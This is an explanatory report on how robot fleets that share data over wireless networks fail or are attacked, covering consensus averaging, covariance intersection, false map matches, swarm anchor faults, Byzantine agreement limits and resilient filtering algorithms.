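# Safety risks of robot fleets that share information over wireless networks

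## What do robots in a fleet share, and what can go wrong?

A robot fleet is a group of robots that exchange information with each other or with a common server. Light-show drones, self-driving taxis and warehouse robots that carry shelves all work in fleets. Because these robots move, they exchange almost all of this information by radio. The shared information lets a robot act on things beyond the reach of its own sensors, such as a cyclist behind a parked truck or a jam three aisles away, but the robot often cannot check what it receives.

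Amazon told its shareholders in April 2026 that it had over one million robots in the warehouses where it packs customers' orders. The robotaxi company Waymo had 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Dimauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports* (Collins, 2026) gives an interim target of 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and counts 15 US cities with service. These totals overstate how many robots exchange messages directly, since Amazon's robots work in hundreds of separate buildings. The number of machines that depend on the same server, map or software version matters more for safety, and it can't be determined from a fleet's size alone.

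### Four kinds of content

The most frequent messages contain a robot's state, including its position, speed and remaining battery. *DeepFleet* (Amazon Robotics, 2025), a paper on models that predict warehouse traffic, represents a robot's state as s = (p, θ, g, ℓ), for position, heading, goal and load. For example, a message might report that a robot is at a certain floor marker, facing north, bound for a workstation and carrying a shelf. This information is out of date within seconds, so robots send it repeatedly.

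Robots in a fleet may share sensed data about their surroundings. For example, a roadside camera may send an approaching car the outline of a cyclist whom the car cannot see. Merging such data from several vehicles or robots into one picture is called collaborative perception. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 400 publications, distinguishes three ways of doing it. Early fusion merges raw data, such as the distances that a lidar sensor measures with laser pulses. Intermediate fusion merges features, the numerical summaries that a neural network computes from the raw data. Late fusion merges finished lists of objects. A list of objects takes up little radio capacity, but it contains almost nothing the receiver could use to check whether the cyclist was there. Most of the evidence on all three methods comes from simulation and prepared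 datasets, as Hu and colleagues note, so good results are weaker evidence of performance in open traffic than they seem.

Robots also share what they have learned, including maps and trained models. When several robots explore a building, each sends its part of the map, and the fleet joins the parts. Amazon trained the *DeepFleet* models on movement data from hundreds of thousands of robots, and intends them for tasks such as forecasting congestion and choosing routes. In federated learning, robots share changes to a model but keep their raw data. Errors in learned content can last longer than an error in a robot's position, which the next update overwrites. For example, a wall that does not exist can stay in a shared map until somebody removes it.

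Finally, instructions direct a robot to do something, such as fetch a shelf, stop or fly a particular path. Before a drone show, for example, the operator sends the drones a file with their flight paths, which they follow after take-off. A report can also work as an instruction, as when a car reports that it is braking hard and the car behind brakes automatically on receiving the message.

### Through a server, robot to robot, or both

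*An Investigation of Byzantine Threats in Multi-Robot Systems* (Deng, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes the two basic arrangements. In a centralized fleet, one machine collects information from all the robots, makes the decisions and sends out instructions. That machine may be a cloud server, a computer on site or a powerful robot in the fleet. Every robot depends on it, its software and the link to it. A flaw at the centre can cause a common-mode failure, in which many machines fail together because they depend on the same flawed part, model or service. Simultaneous stops do occur, as with the robotaxis in Wuhan, China.

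In a decentralized fleet, robots exchange messages directly and each decides for itself, so no single computer can halt everything. Each robot depends instead on having enough reliable neighbours within range, but has little way to judge their reliability. Deng and colleagues point out that a robot with limited sensing and radio range knows neither the whole situation nor what its neighbours did earlier.

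Many fleets combine central and onboard control. Amazon's Hercules, a low drive unit that carries shelves, takes its overall direction from central planning software but, according to Amazon, makes key decisions about its own movement. It uses a forward-facing camera to distinguish people from shelves and other robots. Because it depends on the central software for its work but on its own camera to avoid collisions, losing the link should disrupt deliveries before it leads to an injury, provided the robot can stop safely without the link.

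The choice of radio adds its own dependencies. Warehouses and drone shows usually use Wi-Fi, with access points that the operator must set up and maintain. Wi-Fi can also run without them, as a mesh in which each robot passes data to nearby robots. Bluetooth reaches a few tens of metres at most in ordinary use. That is enough for setting up or servicing a robot from a phone, but it also means a stranger nearby can try to connect. Robotaxis use mobile networks, which cover whole cities, so their operators rely on a phone company's masts and exchanges.

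Direct vehicle radio, such as IEEE 802.11p, a relative of Wi-Fi, lets cars exchange messages with each other and with roadside units over a few hundred metres without a mast. European standards define two common message types for it. The CAM regularly broadcasts a car's position and speed, and the DENM warns about a hazard. A car that uses these has to handle messages from vehicles that other companies made and that it has had no earlier contact with.

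### Kinds of fault

The simplest fault is a robot that stops sending messages. *Fault and Byzantine Tolerant Self-stabilizing Mobile Robots Gathering* (2016) defines a crashed robot as one that stops for good, stays where it stopped, and gives the other robots no way of detecting the crash. The last condition is realistic when robots rely on radio rather than sight, because after two seconds without a message, a neighbour cannot tell whether the sender has crashed, is out of range or is just slow.

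A robot may also lose some messages and deliver others. Computer scientists call this an omission fault, and *Topological Self-Stabilization with Name-Passing Process Calculi* (2016) counts failures to receive as well as failures to send. The robot still follows its program, but some events that should happen are missing. In *AMECOS* (2024), a framework for describing distributed systems, a crash is the special case in which all events are missing from some moment on. A message that arrives too late for the decision it should have informed is as useless as a lost one, and it does more harm if the receiver treats it as current.

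Some robots consistently send wrong values. For example, a robot with a badly calibrated camera may read every red as slightly orange and report the same orange to all its neighbours. This is a problem, but a manageable one, because the neighbours all receive the same wrong value and can compare it with their own readings.

A Byzantine robot may send or do anything, because of a fault or because someone controls it. (The name comes from a 1982 thought experiment about generals, some of them traitors, who have to agree on a plan by messenger.) Such a robot may send different messages to different robots. Suppose robot C signals to A that it will pass on the left, and to B that it will pass on the right. Each message is plausible alone, so A and B can detect the contradiction only by comparing messages. Even then, A cannot rule out that B altered the message from C. A Byzantine robot may also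 stay silent or drop every third message, so the category includes all the milder faults. Designers like the category because a fleet that withstands Byzantine robots also withstands robots with milder faults, as long as few enough robots are faulty.

### Accident or attack?

A robot receiving information from another often cannot tell a fault from an attack. In *Swarm Oracle*, Pacheco, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out that a robot that sends no observations because its wheels are broken looks like one that has stopped on purpose, and that a dirty sensor produces the same false report as a lie. They therefore built a procedure for reaching agreement that treats faults and attacks alike. They tested it on twelve small wheeled robots, linked by a Wi-Fi mesh, that had to agree on the colour of a landmark. In some of the 200 trials, up to four robots attacked by reporting false landmarks,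 withholding their votes, doing both, or blocking the others' view and shining blue lights. The group rejected every false proposal that came from an attacker. It also rejected two false proposals caused by unintended faults in readings of the right landmark.

Attackers can coordinate their actions and time them to coincide with other robots' faults, so failure rates from ordinary operation are a poor guide to what a deliberate attack could do. Accidental faults can also coincide when one cause affects many robots, as happened in a well-documented case at a drone show in Orlando, Florida, on 21 December 2024.

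The *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* from the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, describes a show with 500 drones on a Wi-Fi network. At first, about five drones did not accept the launch data. The crew worked on the access points, found all 500 drones on the network about five minutes before showtime, and rebooted the fleet. All systems then showed green on all but two drones, which the crew removed. But the file with the final flight paths had never been sent to the drones. They rose unevenly, shifted position and collided, and many fell. One struck a child in the face and chest, causing serious injuries.

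The operator's review of the logs also found that the show's position was rotated by 7 degrees. That rotation moves a point 100 metres from the pivot by about 12 metres, and here it brought the drones' software boundary too close to the audience. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, later suspended a remote pilot's licence for multiple safety violations at the show. No attack was involved, but someone with access to the show computers could have caused much the same result, and a drone in the air could not have detected the difference.

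Checking the sender would not have helped in Orlando, because the drones were following their rightful operator. Authentication means checking who sent a message, usually with a digital signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce. It guards against spoofing, which means faking the source of a signal or message, but it does not show that the content is true. A robot with a valid identity can still send invented or altered sensor data, which is called data fabrication, and a robot with a dirty lens will sign its incorrect readings too.

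Deng and colleagues give the example of three robots patrolling under a control station. An attacker controls Robot 1 and makes it send the station a false record of its path. The station marks certain checkpoints as visited and removes them from the other robots' tasks, so no robot visits them. Verifying the sender would not expose the false record, because the message does come from Robot 1. In simulation and on three real robots, the team showed that false messages from one robot could disrupt task allocation, corrupt a shared map or send other robots to the wrong jobs. Three laboratory robots differ greatly from a commercial fleet, but the weakness is that the receiver accepts false reports as true, and a larger fleet does not remove it.

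### One message, from sensor to brakes

The physical harm a bad message does depends on what the receiving robot does with it and where that robot works. In the experiment by Pacheco and colleagues, a block of reports took 5.5 seconds on average to reach another robot. That delay hardly matters when slow robots are agreeing on a colour, but a car at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) covers 110 metres in that time. Hercules robots work in areas that only authorized specialists may enter, so a bad route there is more likely to cause a jam than an injury.

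In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues define terms that apply to both accidents and attacks. A fault, such as a scratched lens or an intruder, causes an error, which is a wrong value in the system. A failure occurs when the system does the wrong thing. There are several places to catch the error before it causes a failure. For example, car A is driving in front of car B, and only A can see an obstacle ahead.

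1. A's lidar measures the distance to the obstacle. The reading can be wrong because of rain or dirt, or because somebody aims a false signal at the sensor.

2. A's software turns the laser points into an object and places it on a map that both cars use. For this it needs its own position and heading. If the heading is off by one degree, an object 50 metres away shifts sideways by about 0.9 metres, enough to move a pedestrian from the kerb into the lane.

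3. A writes the message, adds the time and signs it. Whoever controls A can invent an obstacle at this point, or delete a real one, and the signature will still be valid.

4. The radio carries the message to B. Interference or deliberate jamming can destroy it, and a crowded channel can hold it up; B travels 2 metres for every tenth of a second of delay. Another transmitter can also forge a message in A's name, which works if B does not check signatures.

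5. B checks the sender and the time and fits the object into its own picture of the road. Here a correct message can still do damage through misuse. B may treat an old position as a current one, or read the absence of any warning as proof that the road is clear.

6. B's planning software decides, and its control software works the brakes. If B brakes hard on one unconfirmed message, a false warning can cause a rear-end collision. If B always waits for its own sensors to confirm, a true warning gains it almost nothing. Easing off the speed while the sensors look for the obstacle lies between the two, and costs a little time whenever the warning is false.

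B may also report the obstacle to a third car, C. Unless the message records where the observation came from, C cannot tell that the reports it has from A and B are based on the same sensor measurement.

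## How does one wrong reading spread through a fleet?

Robots often share their estimates of a value, such as a temperature or the position of an object they are all tracking, and repeat the exchange until they agree. Engineers call this consensus. It works well with cheap sensors because random errors in different directions partly cancel out. An error that stays the same from round to round does not cancel out, and repeated exchange can spread it to every robot in the fleet, even without an attacker.

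### Averaging with a stuck sensor

In the simplest form of consensus, each robot repeatedly replaces its value with a weighted average of its own value and those it receives:

x_i(t+1) = Σ_j w_ij x_j(t)

Here x_i(t) is the value that robot i holds in round t, and w_ij is the weight it gives to robot j's value. Each robot's weights, including the weight for its own value, add up to 1.

Suppose five robots in a hall, all in radio contact, measure the temperature and read 20, 21, 19, 20 and 60 degrees. If every robot keeps replacing its value with the average of all five, giving each a weight of one fifth, they all reach 28 degrees after one round and stay there. The last robot's 40-degree error has become an 8-degree error in every robot.

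The result is much worse if the last robot never updates its value because its sensor is stuck and its software sends the raw reading every round. The four good robots again move to 28. In the next round, each of them averages four values of 28 and one of 60, which gives 34.4, and the round after that gives 39.5. The distance to 60 shrinks by a fifth each round, so after t rounds the good robots hold 60 − 40 × 0.8^t. That is 55.7 after ten rounds and 59.5 after twenty, and it continues to approach 60.

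A larger fleet only delays this. With 99 good robots and one stuck sensor, the good robots need about 69 rounds to move halfway to 60, compared with about three in the fleet of five, but they still end up there. At ten rounds per second, the extra robots delay the halfway point by less than seven seconds. Removing radio links also only causes a delay, as long as some chain of messages still leads from the stuck robot to each of the others. Meanwhile, the robots agree more and more closely. In the fleet of five, all the robots are within half a degree of each other after twenty rounds, so an operator who judged the fleet by how well its robots agree would think it was working very well.

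Each robot can limit the damage by continuing to use its own measurement. If the good robots give half the weight to their original reading and half to the fleet's average, their estimates settle at an average of about 26.7 degrees instead of 60. However, they no longer agree exactly, because each stays a little closer to its own sensor's reading. Robots can also discard the highest and lowest values before averaging, which works if few enough robots are faulty.

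### Readings that return to their source

Many fleets give more weight to precise sensors than to imprecise ones. The usual measure of precision is the variance, the expected squared error, so a variance of 4 square metres means a typical error of 2 metres. When two measurements are independent, the software weights each by 1/variance and adds these weights to get 1/variance for the combined estimate. Two independent readings with a variance of 4 square metres each give an estimate with a variance of 2 square metres.

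This calculation goes wrong when the readings are not independent. Suppose robot A measures a distance of 10 m to a shelf that is really 15 m away, with a variance of 4. It sends the reading to robot B, which cannot see the shelf and adopts A's value. B then broadcasts the value as its own estimate, and A's software treats it as a second measurement. Engineers call this double counting. After four such echoes, A has counted one reading five times, and its variance appears to be 4/5 = 0.8. If robot C now sends a correct reading of 15 m with a variance of 4, A computes

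(10/0.8 + 15/4) / (1/0.8 + 1/4) = 10.8 m.

Without the echoes, C's reading would have moved the estimate to 12.5 m. A would now need five independent correct readings to get that far. A also understates its uncertainty, reporting a typical error of about 0.8 m when it is off by 4.2 m. Even a planner that left a margin of three typical errors, about 2.4 m, would leave too little.

A reading can also pass through several robots before returning to the one that sent it. Even when no reading returns, the robots' estimates can be correlated. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026), which describes drones that track objects at sea, lists overlapping observations and shared starting assumptions among the causes of this correlation. For instance, two drones that use the same faulty map may report the same wrong position even if neither has received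 data from the other.

Labelling every measurement with its origin would let each robot count it only once. But the labels take up memory and radio capacity, and once a robot has merged many readings into one estimate, its neighbours cannot separate them. A robot can instead subtract what it sent earlier from what comes back if there is only one route between any two robots, but radio networks of moving robots usually have many routes, and the routes change.

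Julier and Uhlmann proposed a remedy that needs no such records, called covariance intersection. (A covariance matrix is the counterpart of the variance for quantities with several components, such as a position.) It combines two estimates with covariances P_A and P_B as follows:

P⁻¹ = ω P_A⁻¹ + (1 − ω) P_B⁻¹, with ω between 0 and 1

Ordinary fusion gives both estimates full weight. In this method, the two weights add up to 1, and the software usually chooses the ω that minimizes the resulting uncertainty. In the example, A's reading and its echo both have a variance of 4, so the result has a variance of 4 for every choice of ω, and further echoes don't change it. When C's reading arrives, equal weights give 12.5 m, the same estimate ordinary fusion would have given without the echoes. But the stated variance remains 4, when it could have been 2, because the method has no way to account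 for C's reading being independent. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives a similar example, in which the method correctly shows no gain in precision.

This caution sacrifices accuracy when the robots' measurements are in fact independent. Ten robots that each measure a distance with a variance of 4 could reach 0.4 by combining their measurements, but covariance intersection leaves the variance at 4. *State Estimation* (2026) explains that the method treats all the data as fully correlated and cannot use any independent information they contain. The loss is smaller when the robots have different information. Suppose one robot measures an object's north–south position with a variance of 1 and its east–west position with a variance of 9, and another robot has these variances reversed. Covariance intersection gives a variance of 1.8 in both directions, which is twice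 the 0.9 of ordinary fusion but far better than the 9 in each robot's weaker direction.

This drawback is unavoidable when combining two estimates whose correlation is unknown. Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues proved in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that covariance intersection gives the best possible guaranteed bound in that case. Better methods can exist for three or more estimates. The drones at sea use covariance intersection for the positions they exchange, which is sensible because they relay information they cannot trace.

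Covariance intersection protects a fleet against false confidence from sharing, but not against a sensor that is itself overconfident. *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection*, a review, describes the guarantee as holding for any degree of unknown correlation. The guarantee still depends on the variances the robots supply. If the stuck thermometer reported 60 degrees with a variance of 0.01 and the good ones reported a variance of 1, the ω that minimises uncertainty would give the stuck one all the weight.

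### One false match in a shared map

A robot exploring a building estimates its path from its own movements, for example by counting wheel turns, and small errors add up. It corrects them when it recognises a place it has visited before. Engineers call this recognition a loop closure and the whole process simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM). In a fleet, a loop closure can also join two robots' maps. If a camera image from robot A matches one from robot B, the software treats both images as showing the same place and connects the maps there.

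Different places, such as two floors of a hotel, often look the same, so a robot can mistake one for another. In their paper on *riMESA*, a mapping method for robot teams, McGann and Kaess (2026) consider such false matches inevitable if the robots operate for long enough.

A single false match does so much damage because the software searches for the positions that minimise the sum of the squared differences between what the robots measured and what the map predicts. A match that is wrong by 50 metres therefore counts as much as 2,500 equally weighted measurements that are each wrong by 1 metre. The software can reduce that one term by moving everything else a little. *Going Places* (2025), a review of place recognition, describes how this warps the entire map as the system tries to bring together two places that are far apart. The error then also affects robots that never went near either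 place.

A common defence is to check the matches against each other in pairs. Suppose one match places A and B at the same loading door, and another places them at the same lift. A's record of its path puts the door and the lift 30 metres apart, but B's record puts them 80 metres apart. The difference is too large to be normal measurement noise, so at least one match must be false. This comparison does not show which one, so the software compares all pairs and keeps the largest set of matches that are all consistent with each other.

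Lajoie, Ramtoula and colleagues (2019), in *DOOR-SLAM*, built this check into a system that runs on the robots without a central server. They split a well-known recording of a car journey into three parts, as if three robots had made it. The average position error was 86.85 metres without the check and 8.00 metres with it. They then flew two drones over a football field, where one patch of grass looks much like another, and the check reduced the error from 22.0 to 2.2 metres. The benefit depended heavily on the check's threshold, and at the most lenient one they tried, which let most false matches through, the error was still 18.3 metres.

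Strict settings also discard good matches. This did little harm on the football field because the drones matched the same places many times. It did more harm in *Above and Below* (2026), where a surface vessel and two underwater robots mapped harbours and shorelines together. Many structures look identical on sonar, so the system needed strict rejection, and the matches it missed increased the underwater robots' position error. The right setting therefore depends on how often the robots see the same places, which an operator may not know beforehand.

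The pairwise check can fail even at a strict setting. Lajoie and colleagues also tried it on laser data from two wheeled robots in a coal mine more than a kilometre long, and it let through one false match between two stretches of tunnel. They suspect that the check relied on a wrong estimate of the measurement noise. More fundamentally, the largest consistent set of matches is probably the true one only if the false matches are random. If robot A drives down one warehouse aisle and robot B drives down an identical aisle next to it, every match between them is false, but the matches are all consistent with each other. The check would accept them all, and the shared map would show the two aisles as one.

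Later systems changed how they reject matches. The first version of *Kimera-Multi* (2020), a mapping system for robot teams, used the pairwise check. The fuller version, *Kimera-Multi* (2021), uses graduated non-convexity, which starts with the ordinary squared errors and gradually changes the formula so that badly fitting matches lose their influence. This can give accurate maps, but McGann and Kaess judge the computation too heavy for nearly any real-time use. In their method, each robot solves its part of the problem and compares results with another robot whenever the two have a connection. On real-world data, it was more than seven times as accurate as two earlier methods designed for continuous mapping.

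Other work tries to improve the matches themselves. *Language-Grounded Hierarchical Planning and Execution with Multi-Robot 3D Scene Graphs* (Strader et al., 2025) matches arrangements of objects, which change less with the viewing angle than image details do. The system rejects matches that do not fit and merges the maps. The robots then carry out plans using the merged map, so a false match that got through would affect where they drive. *3D Foundation Model-Based Loop Closing for Decentralized Collaborative SLAM* (2026) uses large pretrained vision models to link the robots' views, but still treats look-alike places as a source of false measurements.

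### Robots that fail only partly

A robot can also hold back a group even when every message it sends is true. This happens in swarms, which are decentralized fleets of simple robots that sense and communicate only locally. Engineers long assumed that swarms tolerate faults well because no single robot is essential.

In *Safety in Numbers*, Winfield and Nembrini (2005) examined this assumption for a swarm of robots that stays together by radio. Each robot regularly broadcasts its presence and a list of the neighbours it can hear, and turns round when it seems to be losing contact with the group. The swarm moves towards a beacon and surrounds it. Winfield and Nembrini judged how each of six kinds of fault, if it occurred in a few robots, would affect each of five group behaviours. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect, 9 had a minor effect and 6 had a serious one.

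All six serious cases involved a robot that could no longer travel but was otherwise working. If its motors fail, its radio keeps announcing its presence, so the others keep trying to stay near it and it acts as an anchor. A robot that loses all power does far less harm, because the others drive around it. The analysis was mostly done on paper, so it identified the dangerous fault but didn't measure how much harm it does.

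In *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Bjerknes and Winfield tested ten small robots that moved together towards an infrared beacon. The robots detected each other by flashing infrared light instead of using radio. The researchers switched off one or two robots completely, or only their motors, and timed how long the rest took to get away from them, with ten runs for each case.

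| Fault | Average time to leave the failed robots behind |
|---|---|
| None (time to cover the same distance) | 328 s |
| One robot completely dead | 387 s |
| Two robots completely dead | 453 s |
| One robot with dead motors only | 879 s |
| Two robots with dead motors only | 1,279 s, in the 6 runs that succeeded |

In the other four runs with two robots whose motors had failed, the group never reached the beacon. Even in the successful runs, up to three healthy robots stayed behind with the failed ones.

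Bjerknes and Winfield calculated that adding robots makes a swarm of this kind less reliable. A larger swarm moves more slowly and has further to go before its last member is clear of a failed robot, so the recovery time grows in proportion to the number of robots, by about 88 seconds per robot. A swarm of 40 needs almost an hour to recover. They assumed that each robot runs for eight hours on average before it fails, and that the swarm can cope with 10% of its robots failing, which is four robots in a swarm of 40. Between four and five can be expected to fail during that hour, and the swarm's modelled reliability is 0.5.

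More reliable robots help more than additional ones. Raising the time between failures to 24 hours increases the largest swarm with a reliability of 0.9 from 20 robots to 70. These figures are rough, because the model applies the 10% limit from experiments with ten robots to much larger groups and assumes that every fault is of the worst kind. The explanation for why reliability declines as swarms grow is more convincing than the exact numbers, since it applies to any group in which recovery takes longer as the group grows. *Exogenous Fault Detection in Swarm Robotic Systems* (Millard, 2016) likewise concludes that adding robots cannot solve the problems caused by partly failed ones, and that a swarm has to deal with these failures actively.

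To do that, the swarm has to find them. A monitor that checks for missing messages would detect the dead robot, which is nearly harmless, but miss the anchor, which is still sending. To detect the anchor, it would have to compare what a robot reports with how it moves. Many faults develop gradually, so *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) proposes dealing with a robot before it fails. In almost all the cases tested, this did at least as well as waiting for the failure.

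### When fewer links help

Information that was once correct can also become a problem if a group keeps relying on it after the world has changed. Talamali, Saha and colleagues (2021), in *When less is more*, studied this with 50 Kilobots, small, very simple robots that had to agree on the best of several sites. Each robot remembers one site and broadcasts its location, more often if it measured a high quality there. A robot that receives messages picks one at random. If that message names a different site, the robot drops its choice and chooses again based on what its neighbours broadcast next.

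All the robots initially agreed on a site of quality 0.6, and then a site of quality 0.8 appeared. The team ran 100 simulations and six experiments with real robots for each of two radio ranges. The swarm switched to the better site every time with the short range, but did not switch reliably when each robot could reach all the others.

The first robots to find the new site are a small minority. If a robot has 49 others in range, it has roughly a 1 in 49 chance of picking a particular discoverer's message, compared with 1 in 4 if it has four neighbours. With a long range, the discoverers also receive almost only messages favouring the old site and soon give up the new one. With a short range, a few robots in one part of the arena can agree on the better site, and their agreement can spread from there.

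A medium range works best, because at very short ranges the robots rarely meet and the swarm adapts slowly. Talamali and colleagues also found that a long range is better when information only has to spread quickly and the robots do not vote on it, as with a fire alarm. A shorter range would not help the robots with the stuck thermometer, since averaging would still take them to 60 degrees. Unlike those robots, the Kilobots pass on where a site is but not how good it is. Every robot that adopts a site goes there and measures the quality itself, so one robot's bad measurement does not spread to the rest.

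*Visual social information use in collective foraging* later reported simulations of robots searching for food, which suggest that limited sight may make groups more adaptable in a similar way. This evidence is indirect because nobody had yet repeated the simulations with real robots.

How a robot handles disagreement can matter as much as how many neighbours it has. Robohub's *Robust distributed decision-making in robot swarms* (2017) describes an experiment in which 400 Kilobots chose between two options while about 10% of them malfunctioned and signalled at random. When robots copied a random neighbour, on average fewer than 90% of them settled on the better option. When robots that received a conflicting signal became undecided instead of switching immediately, all the working robots settled on the better option in just over four minutes, though copying led to a faster decision. Forty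 faulty robots that all signalled the worse option would have been a harder test, because the random signals supported both options.

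## How many faulty or lying robots can a fleet tolerate?

Unlike the malfunctioning Kilobots, Byzantine robots can all push a fleet in the same wrong direction. If robots cannot sign their messages, the fleet can still agree as long as fewer than a third of its robots are Byzantine. Signatures raise this limit, and missing radio links lower it. A fleet can sometimes tolerate more Byzantine robots if its robots can check each other's reports instead of only comparing numbers.

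### Why three robots cannot cope with one liar

In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease imagine a general who sends an order to other generals. Any of them, including the sender, may be a traitor. All loyal receivers have to follow the same order, and if the sender is loyal, it has to be the order he gave. The paper proves that with unsigned messages, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to do this despite f traitors. A fleet therefore needs four robots to tolerate one Byzantine robot, seven to tolerate two and 31 to tolerate ten.

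The example of robot C, which may tell A "left" and B "right", also shows why three robots are too few to tolerate one liar. Suppose A and B have to obey C if C is honest. If C tells A "left" but B reports that C said "right", A cannot tell whether B or C is lying. It has to go left, in case C is honest. By the same reasoning, B has to go right if C tells it "right", whatever A reports. So if C gives them different orders, A goes left and B goes right, and the honest robots disagree.

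The same limit applies to larger groups. For example, six robots cannot tolerate two Byzantine ones. If they could, three computers could tolerate one faulty computer by each running the programs of two robots, but three computers cannot tolerate a faulty one.

A fourth robot, D, solves the problem. C sends its order to A, B and D, and each of them passes what it received to the other two and follows the majority. If C is honest and D lies, A has two copies of the true order and one false one. If C is the liar, the other three are honest, so they end up with the same three orders and make the same choice. This takes nine messages. Tolerating more liars takes more rounds of relaying, and with ten robots, three of them Byzantine, a single order takes 3,609 messages. The procedure also assumes that every message arrives, that the receiver knows who sent it and that a robot notices when a message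 is missing, none of which radio guarantees.

Signatures help because B can no longer invent an order from C. If C signs two contradictory orders, A and B can show them to each other and prove that C is lying. Lamport and colleagues showed that with signed orders, the loyal generals can agree on an order despite any number of traitors. In an earlier paper, *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, Pease, Shostak and Lamport stated that 2f + 1 members are enough with signatures, which leaves the honest ones in the majority. Robots need that majority when they vote on their own measurements, because a Byzantine robot can sign a false reading.

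All these limits are on the number of faulty robots, whatever caused the faults. If the operator installs the same flawed software on every robot, f equals the size of the fleet, and voting among the robots will not help.

### Discarding the extreme values

Robots in a large fleet can rarely all hear each other, and for something like a temperature they only need to end up close together. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, analysed a filter for this situation called W-MSR (weighted mean subsequence reduced). A robot needs only its neighbours' values and a number F, the most Byzantine neighbours that the designer expects it to have. In every round, each robot does the following:

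1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
2. Of the values above its own, it drops the F highest, or all of them if there are fewer than F. It does the same with the lowest values below its own.
3. It averages the remaining values with its own.

The five thermometers with readings of 20, 21, 19, 20 and a stuck 60 show the effect. With F = 1, the first round goes like this for the four good robots:

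| Own value | Dropped from above | Dropped from below | Values averaged | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 19 | 20, 21, 20 | 20.3 |
| 21 | 60 | 19 | 21, 20, 20 | 20.3 |
| 19 | 60 | none | 19, 20, 21, 20 | 20.0 |
| 20 | 60 | 19 | 20, 20, 21 | 20.3 |

The good robots settle at 20.3, whereas plain averaging took them to 60. The result is slightly above 20, the average of the four good readings, because three of the robots drop the correct 19 as well as the 60.

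A lying robot can do a little more damage by reporting plausible values. If it reports 19 in every round, the others settle at about 19.6. LeBlanc and colleagues proved that the honest robots' values never leave the range in which they started, as long as no robot has more than F Byzantine neighbours. But in their simulated network of 14 robots, one well-connected liar could pull the others to any value in that range by reporting that value in every round.

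A value between those proposed by honest robots is acceptable for some quantities but not others. If honest robots report temperatures of 19 and 21 degrees, any value in between is a reasonable estimate. But if some honest robots propose passing five metres to the left of an obstacle and others five metres to the right, the range between them includes the obstacle.

### Enough links in the right places

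The filter keeps values within the honest range in any network, but it brings the robots to agreement only if the network has enough links in the right places. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with eight robots in two groups of four. Each robot hears every other robot in its own group and exactly two in the other group. If one group starts at 20 and the other at 30, with F = 2 and no faulty robots, each robot receives two values that differ from its own, drops both and never changes its value. Yet the network is well connected by the usual measure, since cutting it in two would require removing five robots.

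They therefore introduced a different measure, r-robustness. A network is r-robust if, for every two non-overlapping groups of robots, at least one group contains a robot with r or more neighbours outside its group. If a network is (2F + 1)-robust, W-MSR brings the honest robots to agreement even when each has up to F Byzantine neighbours. Suppose one group has high values and another has low ones. A robot with 2F + 1 neighbours outside its group may drop F of their values, and another F may be false, but at least one honest outside value remains in its average and moves it towards the others.

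Five fully connected robots just meet this condition for F = 1. For any two separate groups of robots, the smaller has at most two members, and each of them hears from at least three robots outside it, so the network is 3-robust. Four robots are too few, because in a split of two and two, each robot hears from only two outside its group. The five-robot network stays 3-robust if it loses one link, but not if one robot loses two of its four links. The condition is sufficient but not always necessary, so some sparser networks also work.

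Checking a large network is difficult because the number of possible pairs of non-overlapping groups grows quickly, from 90 for five robots to about 1.7 billion for 20. *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* (2025) describes the check as NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast for all large networks. *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks* (2025) replaces it with a stricter but simpler condition on how many neighbours each robot has, which is easier to maintain while robots move. The links don't all have to be present all the time. When LeBlanc and colleagues removed about half of them in nine out of ten rounds, the simulated robots still agreed, but more slowly.

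The designer also has to choose F without knowing how many robots will fail. The guarantee no longer holds if F is too low, but if it is too high, robots drop so many values that they may stop influencing each other, like the two groups of four.

### When the outlier is right

Suppose instead that the fifth thermometer works, and its robot has driven into a corner where something is burning. No other robot is close enough to measure the heat. The other four receive the same numbers as before, so they still drop the 60. The robot near the fire follows the same rule, so it drops the 19 and averages its own 60 with 20, 20 and 21, which gives 30.3. After two more rounds its value is 21.0, and none of the fleet's estimates suggests a fire.

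No value of F, the number of faulty robots the filter is set to tolerate, lets the fleet respond to a lone correct robot and ignore a lone faulty one, because both send the same message. With F = 0, one stuck sensor misleads the whole fleet. With F = 1, at least two robots must measure the fire before the others respond, and with F = 10, at least eleven must.

The robots need more information, which they can often get by moving. A fleet could treat the 60 as an alarm and send a second robot to look while the others carry on. Similarly, robots in the landmark experiment by Pacheco and colleagues looked for the landmark another robot had reported and drove to the closest match before voting on it. Checking takes time, and lying robots can waste more of it by inventing reports. The second robot also has to use its own sensor, since repeating the first robot's reading adds nothing. *Security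 of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a review, lists quorums of robots that have each sensed something independently as a topic that still needs research.

### Accusations instead of averages

Instead of discarding unusual values, robots can look for reports that cannot be true. Wardega, von Hippel and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale*, developed the Decentralized Blocklist Protocol on this basis. They tested it on robots that follow a moving target, most of which cannot see the target themselves. A robot accuses another in any of these cases:

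- The report reached it faster than messages can travel through the network.
- The reported target should have been in its own view, but it saw nothing.
- It can see the target, but too far from the reported position.
- Two reports from the same robot imply that the target moved impossibly fast.

The accuser signs the accusation, and the other robots pass it on. A Byzantine robot can also make false accusations, so the fleet cannot block every accused robot. Instead, each robot looks for the largest set of accuser–accused pairs in which no robot appears twice, and ignores the observations of both robots in each pair. If honest robots never accuse each other, every pair contains at least one Byzantine robot, so the fleet never blocks more honest robots than Byzantine ones. It blocks all the Byzantine robots if each can be paired with a different honest accuser.

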